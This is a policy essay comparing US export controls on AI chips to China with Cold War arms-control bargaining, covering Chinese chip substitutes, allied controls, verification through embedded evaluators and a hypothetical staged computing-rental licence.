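*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, complained that Amodei contradicted himself by accepting the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

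The two aims can go together, but they leave China with little to gain from a deal. At Reykjavik, Reagan similarly asked for deep cuts in Soviet missiles while refusing to limit SDI. Gorbachev later made the cuts anyway because he wanted them for other reasons. Amodei's approach could work the same way if Chinese leaders came to fear uncontrolled AI enough to slow down for their own sake.

His argument also allows for a trade. If an agreement verifiably slowed China's AI development, the United States would have less need to slow it with export controls, so K would fall. Amodei has not proposed this trade, and American leaders have given little sign of wanting it. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Bessent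 also stressed the need to stay ahead.

The domestic politics of export controls are almost the reverse of those of a weapons program. Contractors and armed services usually wanted to keep a missile program, while its opponents wanted to save the money. Nvidia loses sales because of export controls and wants them loosened, while many legislators want them tightened. Companies also dislike licensing delays. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, 56 per cent of semiconductor and information technology companies said their licence reviews averaged more than 180 days, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays.

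A president who wanted to trade an export control for a Chinese concession would have to resist pressure from both industry and Congress. Industry pressure makes Washington more likely to relax the control without getting anything in return, much as Carter held back the neutron bomb. Pressure from Congress makes Washington more likely to keep the control even if China makes a good offer.

### China's own AI chips

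China can reduce its need to buy American AI chips legally by using computing power more efficiently, smuggling chips, or making substitutes. Chatham House emphasises efficiency and smuggling. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite limited computing power. Chatham House concludes that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

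That objection is weaker against using the controls as a bargaining chip, because they only have to be worse for China than a deal would be. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, quote an estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's less advanced H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The extra electricity and equipment are a burden, although an American industry analyst told Lind and Mastanduno that the Chinese were happy to bear it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of the controls.

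China's production of its own AI chips is the closest equivalent to a Cold War counter-buildup. After losing access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used older machines to make a fairly advanced AI chip for Huawei. Huawei is building a research centre to develop its own lithography machines, and the Chinese government is supporting the industry through a $50 billion investment fund.

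China had wanted technological independence long before 2022. CSIS says the controls sped up the effort and won over Chinese companies and officials who had been less committed to it. So the effort is partly an existing plan and partly a reaction, like many of the Soviet projects associated with SDI. China would probably continue it even if Washington lifted the controls.

Chinese substitutes are not yet good enough for everything. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's and could be 17 times more powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest product still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Feith supports the controls, and his comparison of individual chips leaves out China's ability to connect large numbers of weaker ones. But Chinese analysts acknowledge a gap too. Xiang told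 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the lead of the top American models "could persist for quite some time". He named advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, but thought China could at least keep pace with the United States in making AI cheap and widely available.

SMIC's total capacity grew by about a tenth in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That figure includes capacity for many ordinary products, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

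### When the controls are worth most

A missile usually gains bargaining value as its deployment approaches, but export controls may lose value while the holder waits. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, sets out both sides of this argument. If AI has its main effects soon, the controls could limit how much of it China can run during that period. If those effects take ten years or more, China will probably have its own manufacturing by then, and the controls may mainly have cost American companies revenue.

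Rhodium Group's December 2026 estimates compare computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. They cover two contrasting policies, renting computing power to those companies and strictly enforcing the controls.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
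|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures give a rough idea of what relaxing the controls might be worth to China. If the American total in 2030 is the same under both policies, the transactional policy would give Chinese companies 3.4 times as much computing power as strict enforcement if Chinese production grows slowly (17 ÷ 5), but only about 1.7 times as much if it grows quickly (5 ÷ 3).

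The controls therefore lose value only if Chinese chip production succeeds. If it doesn't, strict enforcement would give the United States more leverage in 2030 than in 2027. Nobody knows yet which will happen, and China may be more confident about its factories than the United States is. If the United States wanted to trade the controls away, it would do well to make an offer while China still has reason to doubt its factories.

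### How to check a limit on AI

Satellites could count missile silos, and under the INF Treaty a single banned missile was a violation. A limit on AI training is much harder to check because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one, and a developer can copy a finished model to another site.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. They would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this "the key step" for verifying any agreement to slow down and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators.

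A company that invites evaluators in is very different from a rival government that has to admit foreigners to laboratories it considers vital to its security. Moscow rejected on-site inspection of MIRVs in 1970 and accepted very intrusive inspection of intermediate-range missiles only in 1987. China might also change its mind, but AI may develop too quickly for Washington to wait 17 years. Even with inspectors in the known laboratories, the United States would have to worry about hidden ones.

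China could more easily check the American side of the bargain. It could read the new rule and see whether the AI chips arrived or the rented computing power became available. Its main worry would be that a later administration might reverse the decision, which would be easy to do.

### CoCom, an older system of export controls

Cold War export controls are in some ways a closer precedent for AI-chip controls than missiles are. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was an informal body that met in Paris and eventually had 17 members.

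Lind and Mastanduno report that State Department officials in the Carter years favoured easing export controls to encourage the Soviets to agree to arms control. CSIS's claim that governments never treated export controls as bargaining chips before the recent trade war is therefore too strong. But Lind and Mastanduno rely on one interview and describe no resulting deal, so CSIS may still be right that such trades were not normal practice. Carter and Reagan did tighten controls in response to Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan. Companies complained that policy went on and off like a light switch, and allies objected to turning CoCom into "a political instrument".

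Historians disagree about how well CoCom worked. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge it a success for practical purposes, despite widespread smuggling. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They cite a Pentagon calculation that Soviet theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. They think CoCom held the Soviet Union back less than its economy's difficulty in using the technology it acquired. In one example from Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer. Chinese companies are much better at adapting foreign technology, so there is less reason to expect controls to hold China back for as long.

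CoCom also shows how much the United States depends on its allies. Washington could scrap its own missiles on its own, but Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that China needs to produce advanced semiconductors. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make its submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. In a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies, but European governments told them to fulfil their contracts.

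Allies have more to lose from export controls today than they did during the Cold War. The Soviet bloc accounted for no more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate. According to CSIS, it imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, and its rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 per cent in the first two months.

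Allies that accept such costs will resent Washington if it then trades its own controls away. CSIS warns that they already fear being left "holding the bag". But a deal that left the Dutch and Japanese controls in place would be worth less to China. In 1979 NATO members agreed jointly on both the missiles and the offer to Moscow. The United States has instead negotiated export controls with one ally at a time, so it would need to get its allies to agree jointly before it could make a comparable offer.

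### Paying with computing power

When the United States destroyed its Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union became safer but did not gain a missile. Relaxing an export control, by contrast, gives the rival something it can use. During détente in the 1970s, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno write that the machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

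The problem is worse if the United States wants limits on AI in return. It would be giving China more computing power in exchange for a promise to restrict how China uses such power, and the added capacity would make the limits easier to break.

Washington could try to sell China only AI chips suited to inference, which means running finished models. But the Chinese analyst Chen Jing says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks, so the chips that would be safest to sell are probably the ones China needs least. Inference chips also can't be reliably separated from training chips. Chen considers inference the H200's main strength, yet AI Frontiers notes that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, and that enough H200s might let Chinese developers train competitive models.

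China also has no equivalent control on AI chips to lift. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. The easiest exchange is therefore minerals for AI chips, which is roughly what the two governments arranged in 2025. To seek an AI commitment instead, the United States would have to value it more than the minerals, and American factories may need rare earths more urgently.

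But Goujon and colleagues consider the United States and China about equal in AI models, so a mutual limit on AI could be a fairly even exchange, as in the INF Treaty. Relaxed export controls would then be an additional inducement for China rather than the only American concession.

Export controls also differ from missiles in how a trade could be reversed. A country that has destroyed its missiles may need years to replace them. The United States can reimpose a control in days, but it cannot recall AI chips already delivered. Rented computing power avoids this problem, because an American cloud provider can end the service. For the same reason, Beijing might prefer chips in its own data centres.

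### A staged licence

A limited exchange could reduce some of these risks. In a hypothetical version, neither country's laboratories would train a model above an agreed size until evaluators had examined their safety measures. The United States would let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers under six-month licences.

| Period | What both countries do | Computing power China may rent |
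|---|---|---|
| First six months | List their largest AI laboratories and data centres | Equivalent of 20,000 H200s |
| Second six months | Admit evaluators to three laboratories each | Equivalent of 60,000 H200s |
| Each later six months | Observe the limit, with evaluators in place | Equivalent of 150,000 H200s |

The last amount is about 200 times the threshold above which the November rule requires a licence, but small compared with the estimated one million H200 equivalents that have already reached China despite the restrictions. The licence would therefore have little value unless Washington first reduced smuggling and unlicensed rental. Rhodium Group considers reducing them necessary under either of its two policies.

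Renting would give China a continuing reason to comply. Suppose that in each later six-month period China gains 30 from the rented computing power and loses 20 from the limit, for a net gain of 10. If China broke the limit and the United States found out six months later, China would gain 30 in that period and nothing afterwards. Complying is better as long as China expects the arrangement to last more than two periods, or a year, beyond that one.

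If the United States shipped AI chips instead, China would keep them after breaking the limit. Suppose the chips were still worth 15 in each later period. That is more than the 10 China would gain by complying, so it would do better to break the limit unless it expected much more valuable deliveries later.

Demand for rental is uncertain, because Beijing might reject any arrangement that keeps Chinese companies dependent on American providers. But its protest against the November rule suggests that it is more interested in rental than in another offer of H200s.

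Congress could make the offer credible by writing the controls into law and allowing the licences only while the president certified that China was complying. Congress's 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests similarly depended on Soviet conduct.

Because the amounts are small, the licence should be easier to give up. AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported AI chips to the quality of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. A similar ceiling on rentals might satisfy legislators who want to preserve a lead, but not those who want the largest possible lead.

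If Chinese AI chips improved quickly, China would still give up less by relying on them than by accepting a limit. The United States might then have to license more computing power at each renewal to keep China in the agreement, which would eventually conflict with the ceiling. The arrangement is more likely to produce a few years of restraint than a permanent limit.

Verification is the weakest part of the arrangement. American providers could measure how much computing power Chinese companies rented, but they could not see how China used its own AI chips. The evaluators would know only about the laboratories they could enter. During the first six months, American intelligence could compare China's list of data centres with what it already knew. If large sites were missing, Washington could end the arrangement before it had licensed more than the first 20,000 H200 equivalents.
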